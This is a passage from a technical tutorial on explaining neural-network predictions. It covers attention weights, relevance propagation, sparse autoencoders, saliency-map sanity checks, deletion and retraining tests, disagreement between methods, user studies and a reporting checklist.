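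Subtracting a competing logit also recovers some evidence that a single logit misses. A word can make an answer more likely by lowering competing logits without changing the answer's own. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that their method misses such effects because it explains a single logit.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried explaining differences on real benchmark failures. They looked for the first token where the model went wrong and a replacement from which it could still reach the correct answer. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1, which means that the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the replacement.

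Only 17% of failures on AI agent tasks met these conditions, compared with about 20% on coding and instruction-following and 41% on mathematics. The explanations were informative in only some of these cases. Many failures aren't caused by one bad token, so a user should check that replacing a single token fixes the answer before computing an attribution.

### Attention weights as an explanation

Attention weights are an incomplete explanation of a model's output, even though the network already computes them. For each token, they determine how much of every other token's information goes into the update, but the update also depends on the information itself. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.7 and another has 0.2. At a weight of 1, the first would change the class score by 0.1 and the second by 2. Their actual contributions are therefore 0.07 and 0.4, so the token with the smaller weight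 contributes almost six times as much.

Attention weights also don't depend on the class being explained, so on their own they can't separate the evidence for one class from the evidence for another. Information can travel through several tokens in successive layers, which a single layer's weights don't show. Attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers to trace these routes, but it still doesn't account for what the tokens contain. In Kancharla's examples, rollout highlighted the classification token and structural tokens more than the words that expressed an opinion.

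Jantsch and colleagues nevertheless found that attention can do better than gradients. They ranked the tokens in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then either replaced the top-ranked embeddings with zeros or kept only those. If the ranking is good, the probability of the correct next token falls when the top-ranked embeddings are zeroed and stays high when only they are kept. The table gives the difference between the two results, so higher is better.

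| Method | Completing facts | Answering from a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention from the last token, averaged | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

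Average attention beat Integrated Gradients on all three tasks, though only narrowly on film reviews. The plain gradient did worse than a random ranking on two tasks. Average attention did best when the answer came from one short span, where the last token must get its information. Attention is therefore a reasonable quick way to find the relevant sentence in a passage, but the poor results for rollout show that the quality of the explanation depends heavily on how the user combines the attention weights.

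Other tests rank the methods differently. Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant story to a science passage and measured whether the attributions fell on the passage, which contained the answer. Integrated Gradients and attention rollout both gave more attribution to the story on all four language models. But the scores for the paper's own method ranged from 4.25 to 5.10, even though the paper's definition of the measure limits them to at most 1, so the sizes of the differences are hard to interpret.

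*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* compared attribution methods while keeping the same expected share of the text for each. In the test that keeps the most important words, raw attention averaged 0.493 on one model and 0.461 on the other across five datasets. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.504 and 0.458, and random importance scores got 0.427 and 0.365. Most methods beat the random scores only when more than half the text remained, so they did not reliably find a few words that were enough for the prediction.

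### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and R is relevance. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 4 from one unit and 8 from another, those two units get relevances of 2 and 4. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any share that goes to constant terms.

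Transformers break this rule in two places. Normalization rescales each token by an amount that depends on the token's own values, and attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. One solution is to treat the scaling and the attention weights as constants. Each attention output is then a weighted sum of the other tokens' information, and the formula can divide relevance among the terms of that sum. This explains how the network used the information from those tokens, but not why it attended to them. AttnLRP, a newer version, also sends relevance back through the computation of the attention weights, but as a result it no longer conserves relevance exactly.

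*Layer-wise Target Propagation* belongs to the same broad family. It sends the direction that represents the answer token backwards through the network. Both it and AttnLRP can score every input token with one forward and one backward pass, so they are practical for long prompts. The agent tasks in Tan and colleagues' tests averaged 12,374 tokens.

*Playing the network backward* compares the faithfulness and run time of explanation methods on a vision transformer. It explained ViT-B/16's output for 565 photographs, then removed pixels in order of attribution. The second column shows the average area under the output curve for the first 20% of removals, so lower is better.

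| Method | Area after removing top pixels | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| Kernel SHAP, 80 superpixels | 7.50 | 6.71 |
| Relevance propagation, gamma rule | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 0.10 |

Integrated Gradients scored 7.93, LIME 7.68 and attention rollout 8.06. AttnLRP was the most faithful method by this measure and took about one-seventieth as long as Kernel SHAP. It also came first on a second set of 2,743 test samples. The test favors methods that rank individual pixels well. Kernel SHAP gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so its result is partly due to its low resolution.

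For a transformer whose internals are available, AttnLRP is a strong first choice for locating evidence. Its main practical drawback is that it needs special rules for each type of layer, so an engineer has to check that the software supports the model. Integrated Gradients did worse here, but it is easier to apply to a new design and has firmer guarantees.

### Concept directions and sparse autoencoders

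Applying TCAV to a transformer requires one extra decision. The model produces a separate activation for every token, so the user has to average them or choose one position, such as the classification token or the last token of the prompt. To test whether politeness affects a model's answer, the user collects polite and neutral requests of similar length and topic, then uses the chosen logit in place of the class score.

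The user can also detect a concept in new texts by taking the dot product of each text's activation and the concept's direction, then checking whether the result is high. Unlike TCAV, this doesn't test whether the model's answer depends on the concept.

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labelled examples. It is a small additional network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer from a few active features:

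1. Run the language model on a large collection of text and store the activations.
2. Train an encoder that turns each activation x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero.
3. Train a decoder at the same time. It multiplies each feature by its own direction and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.
4. Adjust both to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ, where λ sets the penalty for active features.
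5. Read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a name.

For example, if one feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can represent the activation (3, 4) with a single feature value of 5. The penalty favors short descriptions like this, whether or not the features match concepts that people find meaningful. If the feature is active mainly on polite requests, a person or another language model might label it "politeness". As with the image clusters from ACE, the label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

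*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with simple directions, using two Gemma 2 language models and 500 concepts. Each method's score is how often it rated a text containing the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The direction given by the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored about 0.94, while sparse autoencoder features chosen by their labels scored about 0.70.

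The concepts came from the autoencoder features' own labels, so the test wasn't biased towards concepts the autoencoders had missed. The score rose to about 0.92 when the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, so much of the gap came from misleading labels rather than useless features. But anyone with labelled examples can compute the difference of averages directly, without training an autoencoder.

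In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features for 113 datasets. They included difficult conditions where the features might have an advantage, such as very few examples, wrong labels and data that differed from the training set. The features beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods didn't consistently improve the results. The features also seemed useful for finding spurious signals and poor-quality data, but simpler methods gave similar results.

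Tan and colleagues decided against building their analysis on sparse features because they must be trained separately for each language model, analyzing them takes a lot of computation and expertise, and existing tools usually handle only short prompts.

The difference of averages detects a concept better than a sparse autoencoder does when the user can name the concept and give examples of it. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when the user doesn't know what to look for, because its features can suggest concepts to test. For example, if a feature seems to respond to hospital names, the user can collect texts with and without them, compute a direction from those texts, and measure how the output changes when the names are removed.

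## Checking an explanation before relying on it

A heatmap can look just as convincing when it hardly depends on the network, so an explanation needs testing before anyone acts on it. It makes sense to start with the quick checks. Resetting a network's weights takes minutes and can rule a method out. A study with real users can take weeks, so it is worth running only on a method that has passed the other checks.

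### Randomize the weights or the labels

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests based on this idea. The weight test has four steps.

1. Compute maps for a few dozen images with the trained network.
2. Reset the last layer to random weights and compute the maps again for the same images and classes.
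3. Reset the layer before it as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new maps are to the originals, for example with a rank correlation.

For the label test, the user shuffles the training labels and trains a second copy of the network on them. A large network can memorize shuffled labels, but on new images it is no more accurate than chance. If the second network's maps match those of the properly trained network, the maps contain no information about how images relate to labels. This test takes a full training run, so many users will run only the weight test. Someone explaining the output of a commercial service can't run either test and has to start with deletion.

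In the weight test, maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM clearly changed, while those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same even when all the network's weights were random. In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Guided backpropagation barely changes because it discards negative gradients. Suppose 100 active units respond to the same edge in an image, and each passes back +1 or −1 at random. In an ordinary backward pass, most of these signals cancel, leaving a total that is typically around 10 in size and whose sign varies between random networks. Guided backpropagation drops every −1, so the total is close to 50 in every random network, and the edge always appears. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion.

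Even the plain gradient can trace edges in an untrained network. For example, suppose an arbitrary, untrained filter subtracts three times each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and its input is a strip of six pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. After the ReLU, only the value at the edge is above zero, so only the two pixels beside the edge have nonzero derivatives, and the gradient map outlines the object without any training.

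With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation of the signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The outline comes from multiplying the gradients by the input. If four pixels have values of 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8 and the baseline is black, average gradients of 1, −2, 2 and 1 give attributions of 0, 0, 1.8 and 0.8. Random gradients of −1, 3, −1 and 2 give 0, 0, −0.9 and 1.6. Without the signs, both maps mark the same two pixels. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as passing both tests, but only the signed rankings pass, not the pictures people look at.

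A method is a poor choice for debugging the user's own network if its explanations stay the same when that network's weights are changed. Passing this test is much weaker evidence in a method's favor, because a program that used the weights to generate random dots would also pass.

### Objections to the randomization tests

The result of comparing maps from a trained and an untrained network depends on the images as well as the method. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, the map for an untrained network that responds to any pen stroke will highlight the digit, and so will a correct map for a trained network. The two maps then match even if the method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network differs from the map for an untrained one.

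In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, the researchers placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked only the relevant photograph for the trained network but both photographs for a random one.

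These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. They don't make it a safe choice, because they are example maps without measurements, and in later debugging experiments on VGG-16, resetting layers again hardly changed its maps. Test images should contain something that the network ought to ignore, so that a map of the whole scene looks different from a map of the evidence for the prediction.

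The tests also give different results for text than for images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied Integrated Gradients with and without its final multiplication by the difference from the baseline. For an image classifier, the maps without the multiplication looked random after three layers were randomized, while the maps with it kept much of the image's structure. For a BERT model that classified sentences by sentiment, both versions changed. A word's score is a sum over its embedding, which has no visible outline to preserve, and positive and negative terms in the sum tend to cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues averaged over only ten examples, but comparing the two versions of a map, as they advise, takes little extra work.

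The choice of similarity measure can also change the test result. *Playing the network backward* repeated the weight test in 2026. The table compares maps from a trained VGG-16 with maps from a copy with random weights in every convolutional and linear layer. A value near zero means the map changed completely.

| Method | Rank correlation of pixels, signs dropped | Correlation of local edge directions |
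|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.08 | 0.87 |

In the middle column, Kernel SHAP looks sensitive to the weights, but in the last column it looks almost independent of them. Both methods divide the image into superpixels before running the network, so the edges in their maps come from the image regardless of the weights. The study left out structural similarity, one of the measures in the 2018 paper, because Binder and colleagues had shown in 2023 that such scores can stay deceptively high after randomization.

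There is no universal threshold for a pass. The plain gradient's rank correlation was 0.15 on ResNet-50 and 0.01 on VGG-16. The measure should match how people will read the map. Signed rank correlation is suitable if they will read signed attributions from a list. If they will look at a picture, someone should put the trained and random maps side by side and see whether anyone can tell them apart.

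### Delete or insert features in order of importance

The next check leaves the trained network unchanged. In the deletion test (Samek and colleagues, 2015), the user removes features one step at a time, starting with the most important, and records the class score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly. The insertion test (Petsiuk and colleagues, 2018) starts with an empty image and restores the most important features first, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly.

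Suppose a photograph has four regions that contribute to the score for "dog": the face adds 4, the body 3, the grass 1 and the sky 0, so the full image scores 8.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, body, grass, sky | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 4, 7, 8, 8 | 6.75 |
| Sky, grass, body, face | 8, 7, 4, 0 | 4.75 | 0, 1, 4, 8 | 3.25 |
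| Mean of all possible rankings | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 |

The last row matters most because it shows that a deletion average of 2.9, which would sound reasonable on its own, is hardly better than a random ranking. For images, an edge detector is a stricter comparison because it often marks the object without using the network.

Running both tests is worthwhile because they can disagree when two regions provide the same evidence. Suppose the network scores 8 if it has either the face or the body, and 0 otherwise. The rankings "face, body, grass, sky" and "face, grass, body, sky" both get a perfect insertion average of 8, since the face alone is enough to score 8. Their deletion averages are 2 and 4, respectively, because the score falls only after both the face and the body are gone.

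Both tests use only the order of the attributions. To test their sizes, a user can remove random sets of features and compare the fall in the score with the sum of their attributions. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) used this measure, known as Sensitivity-n, and found that removing segments of the image instead of scattered pixels made it much less noisy on large photographs. A poor result doesn't always mean the attributions are wrong. In the example where the face or the body is enough, Shapley values correctly split the credit between the two, although removing only one doesn't change the score.

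### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Deleting pixels produces images unlike any in the training data. If a user turns 5,000 scattered pixels grey, the class score may fall because of the grey dots themselves, whether or not the original pixels mattered. Gevaert and colleagues reduced this problem by removing at most 15% of the pixels. Blurring the pixels adds less artificial detail than turning them grey, but it may preserve some of their information.

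They also found that deletion scores with different replacement values were highly correlated, between 0.75 and 0.87 on ImageNet, and called the versions largely redundant. These correlations mean that, for a given method, the same images tended to get high or low scores whichever replacement value was used. The ranking of the methods can still change with the replacement value, as Picard and colleagues found. Anyone who uses deletion to choose a method should therefore repeat it with a second replacement value.

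Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough answer in 2018, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the top 10%, for example, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.
4. Compare the result with that of a network trained after removing 10% of the pixels at random.

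The new network was trained on images with grey patches, so a fall in accuracy is more likely to come from lost information. The method needs many training runs. Testing three explanation methods and a random ranking at five levels of removal takes 20 runs, not counting repeats.

Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the unnatural images. Gevaert and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because the retrained network can use different evidence from the original. Their objection is decisive when the goal is to check one particular network. Suppose a bone-age network relies entirely on a hospital tag, and a correct map marks only the tag. After the user removes every tag, the retrained network can learn from the bones instead. If it is just as accurate as the original, ROAR will give the correct map a poor score.

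The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If a map marks a handwritten 7 exactly, removing those pixels leaves a grey 7. ROAR is better suited to finding which pixels in a dataset contain information about the labels. For a network already in use, a deletion test with two replacement values and a random ranking for comparison takes less compute and more directly checks whether the explanation reflects what the network relies on.

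### Compare methods that answer the same question

Many practitioners check an explanation by running a second method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs. All but one said that the raw values from different methods weren't comparable.

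The researchers built measures from these answers. Suppose LIME's top three features for a defendant are prior crimes (+), age (−) and length of stay (+), while Kernel SHAP's are age (−), prior crimes (+) and sex (+). The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Each shared feature has the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is also 2/3. Neither has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.

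"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on news articles, photographs and two tables of personal data. The comparison used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random variation can't account for much of the disagreement between methods.

- For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some predictions.
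- For news articles, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were in the same position for most pairs of methods.
- For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked superpixels almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked pixels with a correlation of 0.001.

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients measure contribution. On COMPAS, the methods within each pair consistently agreed, but the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients strongly disagreed. Their rankings can differ in this way even when every method works correctly.

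Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people, about half of them from industry, to choose between conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recently it appeared, another third were about which explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

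Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is the worst of these habits, because it discards the explanations most likely to reveal a fault. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and suspected that the data was biased. That suspicion is a reason to test how the model uses race, regardless of which method is more popular.

Sarpong and Commey propose a better procedure. The user first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and their rules for removing features. Next, the user reruns each method with more samples or steps to see how much of the difference is approximation error. The user should report a disagreement as real only if it remains after these checks. The user can often resolve a disagreement by changing the disputed feature and running the model. For example, if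 one method ranks income first and another ranks debt first, the user can replace them one at a time with a typical applicant's value and see which replacement changes the score more.

Agreement between two explanation methods does not by itself show that they are right, because both can make the same error. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both assign zero attribution to black pixels, so both will mark a black object as unimportant even if the network relies on it. LIME and Kernel SHAP may use the same superpixels and replacement colour, and so share any errors these cause.

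### Use published benchmarks with care

A published ranking can suggest which methods to try, but it can't replace tests on the user's own model. Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, using 13 measures and 256 correctly classified images per dataset. Most measures correlated only weakly with each other, and the results differed between datasets. On some datasets, the plain gradient did nearly as well as methods that take far more computation.

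Their comparison of Deep SHAP with DeepLIFT is the clearest case. This version of Deep SHAP runs DeepLIFT with several reference images and averages the results, so it takes several times as much computation. On ImageNet, Deep SHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images by most measures. On the small colour images of CIFAR-10, the two methods were much closer. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure, despite Deep SHAP's stronger theoretical basis. The reversal could be due to the datasets or the networks, because the study used a different network for each dataset, from a small convolutional network for digits to ResNet-18 for ImageNet.

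The 2026 benchmark in *Playing the network backward* shows how much the best-scoring method depends on the measure. The paper tested methods on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, including its own new form of relevance propagation. Lower stability scores are better.

| Method | Attribution inside the object | Peak inside the object | Largest change after a slight disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.41 | 36% | 1.29 |
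| SmoothGrad | 0.52 | 71% | 0.60 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.57 | 96% | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP | 0.64 | 86% | 0.46 |
| New method, standard settings | 0.51 | 72% | 0.17 |
| New method, tuned settings | 0.71 | 83% | 0.73 |

A different method scores best in each numerical column, and AttnLRP scored best in the deletion test on the same photographs. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and LIME had similar deletion scores, so that test would do little to help a user choose among only those three.

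Kernel SHAP's 96% is partly due to the scoring method. All the pixels in a superpixel get the same value, and the researchers counted a hit if any of the top-ranked pixels lay on the object. When they instead scored one pixel drawn at random from the top superpixel, Kernel SHAP lost its lead. The last two rows show the effect of tuning the settings to put the most attribution on the object in 50 validation images. Tuning raised the first column from 0.51 to 0.71 but made the maps less stable and worsened the deletion score from 6.97 to 7.48.

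Gevaert and colleagues recommend running a small benchmark on one's own data. The user tries many measures on a few dozen images, drops those that rank the methods differently from image to image, and keeps only one of any pair that gives the same information. The user then compares each method with random attributions on more images, and finally compares the best few with each other, counting how often each one wins. In their ImageNet test, Grad-CAM beat Deep SHAP on most of the remaining measures, but Deep SHAP won clearly when the test removed whole segments. LIME and Kernel SHAP performed about as well but took much longer. Since Grad-CAM needs by far the least computation of the four, it would be a sensible choice unless fine detail mattered.

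### Test whether the explanation helps its user

A faithful map can still be useless to a doctor or a loan officer. Sarpong and Commey describe Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation: tests on the model alone, simple tasks with ordinary people, and real tasks with experts. Most published evaluations stop at the first level, although the third is often the most relevant to a decision.

User studies give reasons for caution. According to Krishna and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists understood interpretability tools poorly and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a supposedly interpretable model can make people worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes.

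A useful experiment randomly assigns people to groups that see the same cases and predictions. One group gets no explanation, another gets heatmaps, and a third gets related training images with their labels. Training images are a useful comparison because they are easy to understand and may help as much as a heatmap. In the 2022 study of dog-breed classifiers, influential training images lowered people's rating of a faulty classifier as much as heatmaps did. The study needed the group that saw no explanation to show how people would rate the classifiers without one.

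A user test of an explanation should measure the quality of people's decisions, since their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In the TCAV study with captioned photographs, people who read saliency maps were about as confident when wrong as when right. The test cases also need to include enough of the model's mistakes to report results for them separately. For example, if a model is right on 80 of 100 scans, the test should report people's decisions on the other 20 separately.

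| Group | Correct predictions accepted, of 80 | Wrong predictions rejected, of 20 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Prediction and heatmap | 78 | 6 | 84 |

In this example, people with heatmaps make two more correct decisions in total but catch half as many of the model's mistakes. Someone who accepted every prediction would get 80 right, so the heatmaps may just have made people more willing to agree with the model. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error would do, and for a medical scan it probably isn't.

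### Report the target, settings and checks

Two people can apply Integrated Gradients to the same photograph and get different maps because one explained a probability using a black baseline and the other explained a class score using a blurred baseline. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that would let a reader notice these differences, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. The table applies the checklist to an invented Integrated Gradients map from a bone-age network. The last two rows are additions to the checklist.

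| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and target | Bone-age network trained on hand radiographs; class score for "pre-puberty" |
| Features and display | Single pixels; signs kept; brightest 1% capped for display |
| Baseline | All-black and all-white images, attributions averaged |
| Meaning of "absent" | The pixel has the baseline's value |
| Path or sampling | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Guarantees | Completeness for each baseline |
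| Approximation error and randomness | Completeness gap below 1%; no random sampling |
| Randomization test | Signed rank correlation of 0.02 after resetting the last layer |
| Faithfulness and stability | Deletion beat random rankings on 46 of 50 images; rank correlation of 0.9 after adding slight noise |
| Known weaknesses | Mid-grey pixels may get too little credit |
| Layer | None; for Grad-CAM or TCAV, the layer's name and whether the values come before or after the activation function |
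| Software | Library, version number and any settings changed from the defaults |

The report should state the layer used, because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave different maps on EfficientNet only when the program read the activations too early. It should also state the software version, because defaults and even the meaning of a method's name can differ between libraries. For sampled methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, the row on approximation error should give the number of samples, random seed and variation between runs.

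The list of guarantees is the least important item, since a reader can work it out from the method and its settings. If a figure has room for only one line of caption, that line should name the method, the target and the baseline. The raw attributions should go in a file alongside the picture, because nobody can recover the signs or check completeness from a coloured heatmap.
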